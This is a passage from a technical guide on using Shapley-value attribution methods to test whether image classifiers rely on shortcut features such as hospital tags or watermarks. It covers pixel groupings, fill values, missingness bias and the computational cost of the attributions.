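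People also preferred the ShapBPT maps. Twenty graduate students each ranked four kinds of map for four photographs, which gave 80 rankings. ShapBPT came first in 41 and had a mean rank of 1.79, while the axis-aligned tree came last in 38 and had a mean rank of 3.24. The students said they liked the crisp, uncluttered maps, though a crisp map can still misrepresent what the classifier relies on.

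Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) got more mixed results in *MorphoSHAP*, which compared the two trees on five datasets, averaging over three network designs. The axis-aligned tree had the better insertion score on four datasets, and ShapBPT had the better deletion score on four. On ImageNet, for example, insertion was 0.847 for the axis-aligned tree and 0.792 for ShapBPT, while deletion was 0.280 for the axis-aligned tree and 0.175 for ShapBPT.

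O-Shap also builds a tree from the image, but it uses the classifier to decide which segments to merge. An edge detector first draws the smallest segments. The method then shows the classifier each segment alone and merges adjacent segments with similar scores, usually over four or five levels. This should reduce cancellation, since segments with very different scores, such as +1.2 and −0.9, merge late. But two halves of a watermark may each score zero alone, and the method can then merge them with any other region that scores zero. The proof that the levels of the tree are consistent assumes that a merged segment scores about the average of its parts, which may not be true for a neural network.

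On ImageNet photographs with object masks, O-Shap had a mean overlap of 0.338 with the mask, against 0.278 for SHAP without segmentation and 0.225 for h-Shap. It did worse than both on a measure based on bounding boxes, with 0.471 against 0.615 for SHAP without segmentation and 0.494 for h-Shap. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* compares its segments with axis-aligned and SLIC groups only through example heatmaps, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the grouping.

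Another drawback of O-Shap is that it would draw different groups for the two classifiers the test plan compares, the suspect one and the one trained without the correlation. A difference in the token's attribution could then come from the groups. To avoid this, the analyst should build the tree with one classifier and reuse it for the other.

### Nested shapes

MorphoSHAP uses shapes as players. For each brightness level, it finds connected areas that are darker than that level and connected areas that are at least as bright, then fills their holes. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested. The method discards shapes that overlap too much with ones it has already kept, labels the rest by size and geometry ("small circle", "large elongated structure") and runs KernelSHAP on them. The labels mean the same thing in every photograph, so an analyst can check whether a class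 depends on small rectangles in general, which might mean the classifier relies on tags.

Nested shapes make the SHAP values harder to interpret. A pixel stays visible if any shape containing it is visible, so hiding a tag has no effect while the larger shape around it is visible. Suppose the tag adds 2 to the score and the rest of the larger shape adds 1. SHAP averages the tag's effect when the larger shape is hidden, which is 2, with its effect when the larger shape is visible, which is 0. The tag therefore gets 1 and the larger shape gets 2, even though the tag produced two thirds of the score. The heatmap gives each pixel the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it, so the heatmap's total isn't the classifier's score and shouldn't be used to calculate an object share.

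Pixels outside every shape are never hidden, so if the classifier relies on them, no player gets the credit. Prabhakaran and colleagues also say the method may work less well when predictions depend on fine texture, which would include the texture of many backgrounds.

They compared these shapes with about 50 SLIC superpixels and with both kinds of tree, but not with a plain square grid. Each entry gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

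| Groups | ImageNet | Galaxy10 | EuroSAT | Waterbirds | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC superpixels | 0.736 / 0.223 | 0.776 / 0.138 | 0.616 / 0.364 | 0.890 / 0.337 | 0.445 / 0.157 |
| Axis-aligned tree | 0.847 / 0.280 | 0.843 / 0.083 | 0.683 / 0.384 | 0.889 / 0.280 | 0.552 / 0.143 |
| ShapBPT tree | 0.792 / 0.175 | 0.811 / 0.074 | 0.633 / 0.330 | 0.907 / 0.292 | 0.452 / 0.139 |
| MorphoSHAP shapes | 0.876 / 0.126 | 0.876 / 0.116 | 0.885 / 0.116 | 0.889 / 0.257 | 0.820 / 0.144 |

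MorphoSHAP had a better deletion score than SLIC on all five datasets and a better insertion score on four, with the largest gaps on satellite and tissue images. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because Prabhakaran and colleagues scored MorphoSHAP by adding and removing its own shapes. If the pixels outside those shapes stayed visible, the insertion test started from a partly visible picture, which would raise the score. MorphoSHAP had no advantage on insertion on Waterbirds, the dataset closest to a shortcut check because its backgrounds are correlated with the type of bird.

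### Matching the groups to the question

A stated hypothesis is best tested with a few groups whose boundaries follow the masks. For the hospital tag, the four groups above take 16 queries per radiograph, or 3,200 for the 200 radiographs with a token. The token is the same group in every radiograph, so its median attribution is easy to interpret. The empty corner should be the same size as the token.

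A finer partition is better when nobody knows what the shortcut might be, or when "everything else" gets a large attribution that needs explaining. Superpixels and ShapBPT trees are reasonable choices. If they highlight a suspicious region, the analyst should draw a mask for it and test it as a separate group on new images, because the images that led to the suspicion can't independently confirm it.

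The analyst can also combine the two approaches by starting with a grid or superpixels and cutting in two every group that crosses the edge of a mask. This removes the border error, but it adds some players and creates a few very small ones.

Repeating the analysis with a few other pixel groupings will show whether the conclusion depends on the grouping. The plan should include these alternatives before anyone sees the results, and the classifier, output, fill and images should stay the same across groupings.

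1. Keep the token as one group and divide everything else into 1, 10 and then 50 pieces. If the token's attribution drops sharply, as it did from 1.5 to 0.3 in the hospital example, other regions probably carry the same information.
2. Move the grid by half a cell, or use a different superpixel algorithm. Teneggi and colleagues suggest averaging over shifted partitions to deal with features that fall between quadrants.
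3. Split any large group with an attribution near zero, in case positive and negative parts cancel.

The token's exact attribution will differ between groupings, but it should keep its sign and stay above the control patch's in all of them. If it passes the threshold only when the rest of the image is a single group, the result supports the claim that the classifier can use the token, but not that the token is its main cue.

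## Choosing what replaces hidden pixels

Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 slide small filters across the whole image, so they need a value for every pixel. To hide a group of pixels, such as the hospital token on a radiograph, the analyst has to fill it with other values. The group's attribution therefore depends on the fill as well as on the group's real pixels.

### A fill can reverse the sign

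Suppose a classifier's score is twice the brightness of the sky, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The sky in one photograph has a brightness of 0.8, so the score is 1.6. If we fill hidden pixels with brightness $b$, the sky's attribution is $2(0.8 - b)$.

| Fill | Black | Mid-grey | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the fill | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score of the fully hidden image | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
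| Sky's attribution | +1.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

All three attributions are correct. For the same classifier, this sky raises the score compared with a black sky and lowers it compared with a white one. The claim that the sky counts against this class is therefore meaningless unless the analyst also names the fill. If the fill matches the region, the attribution is zero however much the classifier relies on that region, so a white token could go unnoticed under a white fill.

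A fill of "zero" is ambiguous. Many classifiers first subtract the training set's mean colour $\mu$ from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A zero inserted before normalisation is black, while one inserted afterwards is the mean colour, because $x' = 0$ exactly when $x = \mu$. For ImageNet classifiers the usual means are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, which make a brownish grey. If the mean brightness is 0.45, the sky gets +0.7 from a zero inserted after normalisation and +1.6 from a zero inserted before it. Other classifiers rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, so zero is mid-grey. The simplest check is to take an image just before it enters the network, convert it back to ordinary colours and look at it.

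### Colours, blur and inpainting

Filling a hidden region with a constant colour measures how much the region's real content changes the score compared with a flat patch of that colour. This takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it adds sharp edges and large featureless areas that rarely occur in photographs.

Some analysts fill hidden pixels with the image's mean colour, which clashes less with the rest of the picture. This fill understates the effect of large backgrounds because the mean is close to their colour. If a wolf of brightness 0.3 covers 20% of the picture and snow of brightness 0.9 covers the rest, the mean is 0.78. If the "wolf" score rises by 2 for each unit of background brightness, the snow gets a SHAP value of only +0.24, compared with +0.8 for a mid-grey fill.

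Blur removes fine detail but keeps colours and coarse shapes, so the attribution measures how much the detail matters. It suits thin lettering if it is strong enough to make the letters unreadable. Blurred snow is still white, so SHAP would give snow an attribution near zero even if the classifier recognises it by its colour. If blur is itself the shortcut, as in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, a blur fill would add the shortcut to every region it hid.

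An inpainting model fills the hidden pixels with a plausible continuation of the visible surroundings. The attribution then measures how much the real region differs from that continuation. The pictures look natural, but the model may restore what the analyst wanted to remove. If half of a watermark is visible, the model may complete the letters. If only the wolf is visible, the model may add snow around it, because wolves and snow also appear together in its training photographs. The snow's attribution then shrinks towards zero, and it shrinks more when the correlation behind the shortcut is stronger. The model also has to run again for every coalition, and it has little context when most of the image is hidden.

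### Pixels from other images

Another option is to fill the hidden groups with the same areas of other photographs from the dataset, then average the scores over many of these photographs. This measures how a group differs from what is usually in that area.

A common shortcut gets less credit this way, because many donors contain it too. If a token adds 2 to the logit and 60% of the donors have a token in the same place, hiding the token removes it only 40% of the time, so its credit is 0.8 instead of 2. To test a hypothesis about a specific feature, it is better to use donors without that feature.

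Averaging over donors also takes more queries. With four pixel groups and 20 donors, each of the 15 coalitions that hide something needs 20 queries, and the full image needs one. That makes 301 queries per radiograph instead of 16. In an example with 247 superpixels, *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hidden superpixels with the average of 50 random images from the dataset, which needs only one query per coalition.

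However, scoring an averaged picture can give a different result from scoring each picture separately and averaging the scores. Suppose the score is 1 if a patch is brighter than 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and that the patch has a brightness of 0.9 in half the donors and 0.3 in the other half. The separate scores average to 0.5, but the averaged picture scores 0 because its patch has a brightness of 0.6.

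### Marginal and conditional removal

Donors chosen without regard to the visible part of the image give marginal removal. The alternative is conditional removal, which averages only over images that agree with the visible part. In symbols, with $x'$ a random image from the dataset and $\bar S$ the hidden groups,

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})] - \mathbb{E}\,[f(x')], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S] - \mathbb{E}\,[f(x')].$$

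The two can disagree about whether a shortcut exists. Take a classifier that scores 4 if it finds a horse and 0 if it doesn't, and that ignores the watermark completely. Half the images in the dataset show a horse, but 90% of the watermarked ones do. The average score is therefore 2 over all images and 3.6 over watermarked ones. For a photograph with both a horse and a watermark, the games are:

| | $v$(watermark) | $v$(horse) | $v$(both) | Watermark's attribution | Horse's attribution |
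|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional | 1.6 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Conditional removal gives the watermark 40% of the total, although the classifier never uses it. The 0.8 comes from a correlation in the dataset, as does the credit for body mass index in Chen and colleagues' mortality example.

A shortcut hypothesis is a claim about the classifier, so marginal removal suits it better than conditional removal does. However, marginal removal produces images that could not exist, such as the front of a horse joined to the back of a bus. Conditional removal avoids these, but it needs a good model of which images are likely given the visible parts, and several samples for each coalition. Filling the hidden pixels with an inpainting model is a rough version of conditional removal with one sample.

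### When the classifier reacts to the hiding

Whatever replaces the hidden pixels, partly hidden images differ from those the classifier trained on, so the hiding itself can change the output. This is usually called missingness bias. Jain, Salman and colleagues measured it in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) by blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more patches, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image hidden, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. Predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, so the loss of important content can't explain the effect.

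"Carton" is on that list, which matters when testing the watermark that VGG16 uses to recognise cartons. If VGG16 reacts to black patches as ResNet-50 does, hiding the watermark with black would remove one cue for "carton" but add another, the black patch itself. The watermark's attribution would then come out too low.

Missingness bias can also make a classifier seem to rely on a shortcut when it doesn't. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". Across scans, predictions still shifted towards "healthy" when they avoided blacking out the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. In such a classifier, revealing an irrelevant patch raises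 the "tumour" score, so the patch gets a positive attribution.

Subtracting the attribution of a control patch, an irrelevant patch of the same size, removes part of this error. Suppose blacking out all 16 patches of a scan lowers the "tumour" logit by 4 through the hiding alone, and that this effect depends only on how many patches are black. By symmetry, each patch gets an equal share, 4/16 = +0.25, and by additivity this share is added to the patch's real attribution. Subtracting the control patch's attribution cancels the 0.25 exactly.

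Subtracting the control patch's attribution fails if the patch already looks like the fill. A black corner filled with black doesn't change, so its attribution is zero and subtracting it removes no bias. The empty corner in the hospital plan is therefore a poor control under a black fill. A better control differs from the fill about as much as the token does. Subtraction also fails when the classifier's response to the fill depends on where the filled patches are, for example because they make a sharp edge beside bright tissue.

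The bias is measurable before anyone computes an attribution. Sridhar and colleagues, following Jain and colleagues, compare how often the classifier predicts each class on partly hidden images ($q_c$) and on the originals ($p_c$):

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If a classifier labels 50% of the original scans "healthy" and 90% of the half-hidden ones, the bias is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 = 0.37$. If it instead labels 60% of the half-hidden scans "healthy", the bias is 0.02. A low value is reassuring but not conclusive, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the totals.

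The explanations are also sensitive to the fill. Jain and colleagues explained ResNet-50's predictions with LIME, which, like KernelSHAP, hides regions and fits a linear model to the scores. They used eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs. The explanations agreed barely more than random ones did. The size of the effect may differ for KernelSHAP because it weights its coalitions differently, but it uses the same kind of partly hidden images.

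### Dropping patches in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a token (unrelated to the metal token on a radiograph), which is a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. The network can process any set of these tokens, so the analyst can leave some out instead of filling in the hidden patches. The attribution then comes from comparing the network's output with and without the patch.

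Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer kept most of its predictions even when patches covering large parts of the image were dropped. When a prediction did change, it usually changed to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows example images that a transformer classified correctly with patches dropped and ResNet-50 got wrong with pixels masked. It claims that dropping patches causes no missingness bias.

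This is probably too strong. Sridhar and colleagues modified a transformer to ignore hidden patches in a similar way, and found that a simple correction of the outputs often left less bias than the modification did. Dropping patches also removes the fill colour altogether, so agreement between explanations across fill colours isn't evidence that they are right. The transformer that missed the brain tumour received black patches, so using a transformer doesn't help unless the analyst actually drops the hidden patches.

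Dropping works only for whole patches. If patches are 16 by 16 pixels, a metal marker of 20 by 10 pixels covers parts of at least two, so removing the marker also removes some of its surroundings. The position information in the remaining tokens also reveals which patches are missing.

### Scoring the fills

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared six fills for MorphoSHAP, which uses nested shapes as players. They ran three networks on 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 satellite images. A high insertion score means adding back the top-ranked regions quickly restores the prediction. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

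| Fill | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image mean | 0.882 | 0.252 | 0.630 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 | 0.631 |
| Random noise | 0.852 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 | 0.653 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 | 0.630 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 | 0.449 |

Filling with the image mean gives the best insertion score and filling with white gives the best deletion score, probably because Prabhakaran and colleagues used the same fill to compute the attributions and to score them. If a fill barely disturbs the classifier, the class probability stays high on partly hidden images, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score even if the ranking of the regions is the same. Computing the attributions with one fill and scoring them with all six would separate a fill's effect on the ranking from its effect on the scoring.

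The difference between the insertion and deletion scores is less sensitive to the choice of fill. *SALVAGE* (Naouar, Raum and colleagues, 2025) reports that Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tested 40 ways of masking images. The ranking of attribution methods changed with the masking when they used either score alone, but was consistent when they used the difference. Measured by the difference, five of the six fills are about equally good and black is clearly worse. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute black's poor result mainly to the satellite images.

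MorphoSHAP has been described as highly robust to the choice of fill, which is fair for the insertion and deletion scores if black is left out. But those scores depend only on the order of the regions, so two fills can have similar scores even when the suspected feature's attribution is positive with one and negative with the other.

### Training on partly hidden images

One remedy for unfamiliar inputs is to train the classifier on them. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions then flipped much less often. Hiding the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the predictions faster than hiding random regions after the retraining, but not before it. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers in the same way, which left a bias of only 0.0007 on brain scans, 0.027 on chest radiographs and 0.022 on breast tissue.

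Jain and colleagues spent about 20 hours training ResNet-50 on four graphics processors. Naouar and colleagues trained their classifier for 25 passes through the data, then for another 50 on masked images, and then trained a further network to produce the attributions.

A more serious problem for a shortcut check is that the retrained network isn't the one being tested. When the horse is hidden and the watermark is visible, the correct label is still "horse", so training rewards the network for using the watermark. It could learn a shortcut that the original never used. The attributions apply to the original only if the analyst can show that the two networks behave alike, for example by comparing their accuracy on full images with and without the watermark.

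A surrogate is a second network that learns to predict the original classifier's output for the full image from a partly hidden version, leaving the original unchanged. But if training minimises the squared error, the ideal surrogate returns the original's average output over all images that match the visible part. This is conditional removal, so it would give the unused watermark in the example above the same 0.8.

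Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that needs much less compute. It leaves the network unchanged and replaces its logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that predictions on partly hidden images match those on the full images, and they recommend a separate fit for each fraction of the image hidden. With two classes, each fit sets only six numbers. On the brain scans, the regions that SHAP ranked highest sustained the prediction better after the correction.

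That result doesn't show that MCal helps find shortcuts, and the mathematics suggests a limit. If the analyst explains logits and uses a single $W$ and $b$, the $b$ cancels when the score of the fully hidden image is subtracted. By additivity, the corrected attributions are weighted sums of the original attributions for the different classes. With a single yes-or-no output, the correction multiplies every attribution by the same number, so a token with three times the attribution of the control patch keeps that ratio. Separate fits for different fractions can change the ratio, but they still use only the logits, without identifying which region is missing.

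### Repeating the test with other fills

No fill suits every image, so the analyst should repeat the test with two or three fills that have different faults. As with alternative groupings, they should choose the fills in advance and keep everything else the same.

1. Choose one fill darker than the suspected feature and one lighter, if the feature's colour allows it. For the third, use pixels from images of the same kind without the feature. A white metal token has no lighter fill, so dark grey and mid-grey can serve as the first two.
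2. Look at about 20 filled images. Check that the feature has really gone and that the fill has the intended colour after normalisation.
3. Hide half of the pixel groups at random and compute the bias. If one class takes over, replace the fill before computing any attributions.
4. Compute the attributions for each fill, with a new score for the fully hidden image each time. Compare the feature with a control patch that also differs from the fill.

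The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results. Each entry gives the median attribution of the feature, then that of the control patch.

| Dark fill | Light fill | Images without the feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 / +0.1 | +0.7 / +0.1 | +0.8 / 0.0 | The classifier uses the feature |
| +0.9 / +0.8 | +0.7 / +0.7 | +0.1 / 0.0 | The classifier reacts to the flat patches |
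| +0.6 / 0.0 | −0.4 / 0.0 | +0.1 / 0.0 | The classifier responds to the region's brightness |

The test plan should name one fill as the main one, because the threshold of 0.5 applies to a particular game, and changing the fill changes the game. With the other fills, the feature's SHAP value should keep the same sign and stay clearly above the control patch's. If it doesn't, the analyst should report the disagreement and test the feature by editing it directly, instead of picking the fill that gives the clearest map. Sridhar and colleagues warn that someone who wants to mislead auditors can build a classifier that defeats tests based on hidden pixels, and none of these steps protects against that.

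## Computing the attributions

Once the analyst has chosen the output, the pixel groups and the fill, each group has only one Shapley value. The number of groups mostly determines whether the analyst can compute that value exactly or has to estimate it.

### Scoring every coalition

Each extra group doubles the number of coalitions, so the hospital plan's four groups give 16 and twelve groups would give 4,096. Every group's value comes from the same coalition scores, so computing all twelve values takes no more queries than computing one. The code comments for SHAP's exact explainer recommend scoring every coalition when there are fewer than about 15 features.

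Computing exact Shapley values by scoring every coalition of pixel groups is infeasible even on a coarse grid. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 groups and therefore $2^{49}$ coalitions, about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$. At 1,000 images per second, scoring them all would take almost 18,000 years.

If the hypothesis can be tested with a dozen groups or fewer, exact values are the best choice. They have no sampling error, so anyone who runs the same classifier with the same groups and fill will get the same numbers. A grid or a set of superpixels usually has too many groups for exact values and needs one of the estimates below.

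### Sampling random orders

The simplest estimate uses a random sample of the orders. In each one, a group's credit is the change in score when the group appears, and the estimate is the average of those credits.

The blank and full images need scoring only once, so each order of 49 groups takes 48 new queries. A hundred orders take 4,802.

If a group's credits have a standard deviation of $s$, the average over $m$ orders has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{m}$. In the horse example, the watermark's credit was 2 in three of the six orders and 3 in the other three, so $s = 0.5$. With 100 random orders, the standard error is 0.05. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

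A useful trick is to follow each order with its reverse. The order horse, grass, watermark gives credits of 2, −1 and 2, and the reverse order gives the same regions 1, −1 and 3. The averages, 1.5, −1 and 2.5, are the exact Shapley values. Averaging the two orders is always exact if no effect involves more than two groups, because each group comes before every other group in exactly one of the two orders. But it can be inexact when an effect involves more groups. For example, if the score rises by 6 only when all three regions are visible, the last region added gets all 6, so averaging an order and its reverse gives 3, 0 and 3 instead of 2, 2 and 2.

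### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP reaches the same values by regression. It looks for the numbers $\phi_i$ whose sums over the visible groups best match the scores of the coalitions. With $M$ groups, it minimises

$$\sum_{0<|S|<M} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i = v(N).$$

The weight of a coalition with $s$ visible groups is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

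This weight is infinite for the blank image ($s=0$) and the full image ($s=M$), so the sum of the attributions is a constraint instead of another term in the regression.

For the horse (H), grass (G) and watermark (W), $M = 3$. The weight is $2/(3 \cdot 1 \cdot 2) = 1/3$ for one visible group and $2/(3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1) = 1/3$ for two, so all six coalitions count equally. The constraint is $\phi_H + \phi_G + \phi_W = 3$, and it simplifies the terms with two groups. The horse and grass together score 1, for example, which gives the term $(1 - \phi_H - \phi_G)^2$. Since $\phi_H + \phi_G = 3 - \phi_W$, this equals $(\phi_W - 2)^2$. Rewriting the other two pairs in the same way gives

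$$\underbrace{(\phi_H-2)^2 + (\phi_H-1)^2}_{\text{horse}} + \underbrace{2(\phi_G+1)^2}_{\text{grass}} + \underbrace{(\phi_W-3)^2 + (\phi_W-2)^2}_{\text{watermark}}.$$

Each part has its minimum halfway between its two numbers: 1.5 for the horse, −1 for the grass and 2.5 for the watermark. These values sum to 3, so they satisfy the constraint and are the solution.

The regression does not fit the scores perfectly. It predicts 1.5 for the horse alone, but the actual score is 2. The mismatch comes from the overlap between the horse and the watermark and remains even when the regression includes every coalition, so a poor fit is not a sign that KernelSHAP needs more queries.

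With 49 groups, KernelSHAP has to sample coalitions. The kernel gives the most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. The 98 coalitions with exactly one group visible or exactly one group hidden have 23% of the total weight, so it makes sense to score all of them and sample from the rest. The kernel also gives as much weight to nearly blank pictures as to nearly complete ones, and a badly chosen fill causes the most error in the nearly blank ones.

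A small sample can give badly wrong values. Suppose the sample in the horse example consists of the horse alone and the grass alone. The regression then returns 2 for the horse, −1 for the grass and, to satisfy the constraint, 2 for the watermark. If the sample instead consists of the grass alone and the watermark alone, the regression returns 1 for the horse, −1 for the grass and 3 for the watermark. The horse and the watermark are equally important in the first result, but the watermark is three times as important as the horse in the second.

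Some implementations of KernelSHAP can add a penalty that sets small attributions to zero. The analyst should turn the penalty off for a shortcut check, because it can remove a weak but real effect of the suspected feature and assign its credit to other groups.

### The Partition Explainer's recursion

The Partition Explainer starts at the top of its tree, with the whole image, and repeatedly divides each region's credit between its two halves.

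Rashid and colleagues wrote out the recursion, which they say they could not find in published form. Let $T$ be a region and $Q$ the set of pixels outside it that are currently visible. If the tree cuts $T$ into $T_1$ and $T_2$, the Owen value of a pixel $i$ in $T_1$ is

$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) + \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\,T_1).$$

In words, it is the average of two cases, one with the other half hidden and one with the other half visible. If the explainer doesn't cut $T$ any further, each of its pixels gets an equal share of the region's effect:

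$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \frac{v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)}{|T|}.$$

In one example game, the score rises by 6 only when the horse, grass and watermark are all visible, and the tree first separates the horse from the other two.

1. Score the blank and full images, which gives 0 and 6.
2. Make the first cut. The horse adds 0 if it appears before the grass and watermark, and 6 if it appears after them. It gets the average, 3, and the pair gets the other 3.
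3. Cut the pair with the horse hidden. Neither the grass nor the watermark changes the score, so the watermark gets 0 in this case.
4. Cut the pair again with the horse visible. The watermark adds 0 if it appears before the grass and 6 if it appears after it, which averages to 3.
5. Average the two cases. The watermark gets $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(3) = 1.5$.

If the first cut separates the watermark from the horse and grass, the watermark gets 3 at step 2, and nothing later changes it. All three possible trees give different answers:

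| Tree | Horse | Grass | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| {H}, {G, W} | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| {G}, {H, W} | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| {W}, {H, G} | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Shapley value (no tree) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The choice of tree can therefore change the result of the test. If the plan requires the watermark to have a higher attribution than the horse, the attributions from the third tree confirm the hypothesis and those from the first refute it, for the same classifier and photograph. Both trees allow four of the six orders, but the watermark comes last in two of them under the third tree and in only one under the first.

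The choice of tree doesn't always affect the attributions. According to SHAP's documentation, Owen and Shapley values are the same for linear models. They are also the same if no effect involves more than two groups, because under any tree, each group in a pair comes before the other in half of the orderings. Every tree therefore gives 1.5, −1 and 2.5 for the original horse example. The tree can affect the attributions for a classifier that requires several cues together, or any one of many, because some effects then involve more than two groups.

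Averaging the values over all three trees in the table gives 2 for each region, which is its Shapley value. For a larger tree, averaging over every way of assigning the regions to the tree's positions also gives the Shapley values. Few of those trees would make sense for a photograph, but comparing two or three sensible ones will often show how much an attribution depends on the tree.

### What the tree costs

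Each time the Partition Explainer cuts a region, it makes two queries, one with the first half added to the visible pixels and one with the second. The cut creates four branches, because each half now needs a value with the other half hidden and another with it visible. In a balanced tree of depth $d$, each branch requires the same work at the next level, so the number of queries follows

$$a(d) = 4\,a(d-1) + 2, \qquad a(0) = 0,$$

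which gives $a(d) = \tfrac23(4^d - 1)$. Rashid and colleagues print $4^{d-1}$ in their solution, but that gives zero queries for a single cut, so it must be a slip. Their conclusion that the cost grows in proportion to $4^d$ is correct. The table adds two queries for the blank and full images.

| Depth of the tree | Regions | Queries with the tree | Queries for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
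| 2 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 64 | 2,732 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 8 | 256 | 43,692 | $1.2 \times 10^{77}$ |

A balanced tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ regions, so $4^d$ is the square of the number of regions, which is the quadratic running time given in SHAP's documentation. This saves an enormous number of queries, but splitting a 224 by 224 photograph into single pixels would still require more than a billion.

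The analyst sets a limit on how many times the explainer can query the classifier. The default is 500 queries in a copy of SHAP's *_partition.py* archived in June 2024. Dividing the whole image into 32 regions with a balanced tree would take 684, so under the default limit the explainer has to choose which branches of the tree to split.

### How the explainer chooses the next branch

A branch is one region $T$ together with one set of visible surroundings $Q$. In SHAP's code, each branch waits in a queue with the priority

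$$\text{priority} = w \cdot |v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)|,$$

where the weight $w$ starts at 1 and halves with each cut. The explainer next cuts the branch with the highest priority. When the budget runs out, it spreads the credit of each remaining branch evenly over the branch's pixels.

Rashid and colleagues' text instead sets a region's priority by its total attribution, and their pseudo-code sets it by weight alone. Their released code, ShapBPT's *Source code for shap_bpt.shap_bpt*, follows SHAP's rule by default. The difference matters if a region raises the score by 3 in some surroundings and lowers it by 3 in others. Its total attribution is zero, but under SHAP's rule each of its branches has a high priority, so the explainer will cut it.

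SHAP's rule doesn't help when two features inside the same region cancel. Suppose a horse fills the left half of a photograph and adds 6 to the score, spread evenly over its pixels. On the right, a watermark adds 2.00 and grass subtracts 1.99, so revealing the right half changes the score by only 0.01.

After the first cut, the priority is $\tfrac12 \cdot 6 = 3$ for the horse's branches and 0.005 for the right half's. Each further cut of the horse divides the priority by four, because the weight and the change in score both halve. If the explainer cuts one branch at a time, it makes 1,366 queries before reaching the right half, so with a budget of 500 it never gets there. The right half of the heatmap is then almost colourless and does not show that the watermark adds 2.

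If the grass subtracted 1.70 instead, the right half would have a priority of 0.15, and the explainer would split it after 86 queries. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the priority would be zero, and the explainer would split every branch with a nonzero effect before that one.

Batching reduces the problem near the top of the tree. The explainer takes several branches from the queue at once so that the classifier can score many images together. With ShapBPT's default of 64 queries per batch, the first three batches split every available branch, whatever its priority, and divide the image into eight pieces. The watermark described above would probably end up in a different piece from at least some of the grass. Cancellation can still happen within a piece. Changing the batch size can also change the attributions, so the analyst should report the batch size along with the budget.

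If the explainer computes attributions for several classes in one run, SHAP's code sets the priority by whichever class changes most, so it may use its budget on regions that matter only to a class that isn't being studied. For a hypothesis about "wolf" against "dog", it is better to give the explainer the difference between the two logits as a single output. Two separate runs, one for each class, would divide the image differently, so subtracting one map from the other would mix attributions for different regions.

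Small features are difficult even without cancellation. To cut out a region $k$ levels down in all possible surroundings, the explainer needs $2(2^k - 1)$ queries. Seven levels take 254 queries and eight take 510, so a budget of 500 reaches seven levels at most, even if every query goes toward that region. In a 224 by 224 photograph with an axis-aligned tree, the smallest rectangle it can reach is 14 by 28 pixels, about twice the area of a 20 by 10 hospital token. This is another reason to make a suspected token a separate group from the start.

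### Training a network to predict the attributions

All these methods repeat their computation for each new image. A trained explainer is a second network that takes an image and returns an attribution for each patch in a single pass.

FastSHAP (Jethani et al., 2022) trains an explainer network with a least-squares objective like KernelSHAP's. Each training step hides random patches in some training images and scores the masked images with the classifier. It then adjusts the explainer so that the attributions of each image's visible patches add up to something closer to its score. ViT Shapley (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2023) does the same with a vision transformer as the explainer.

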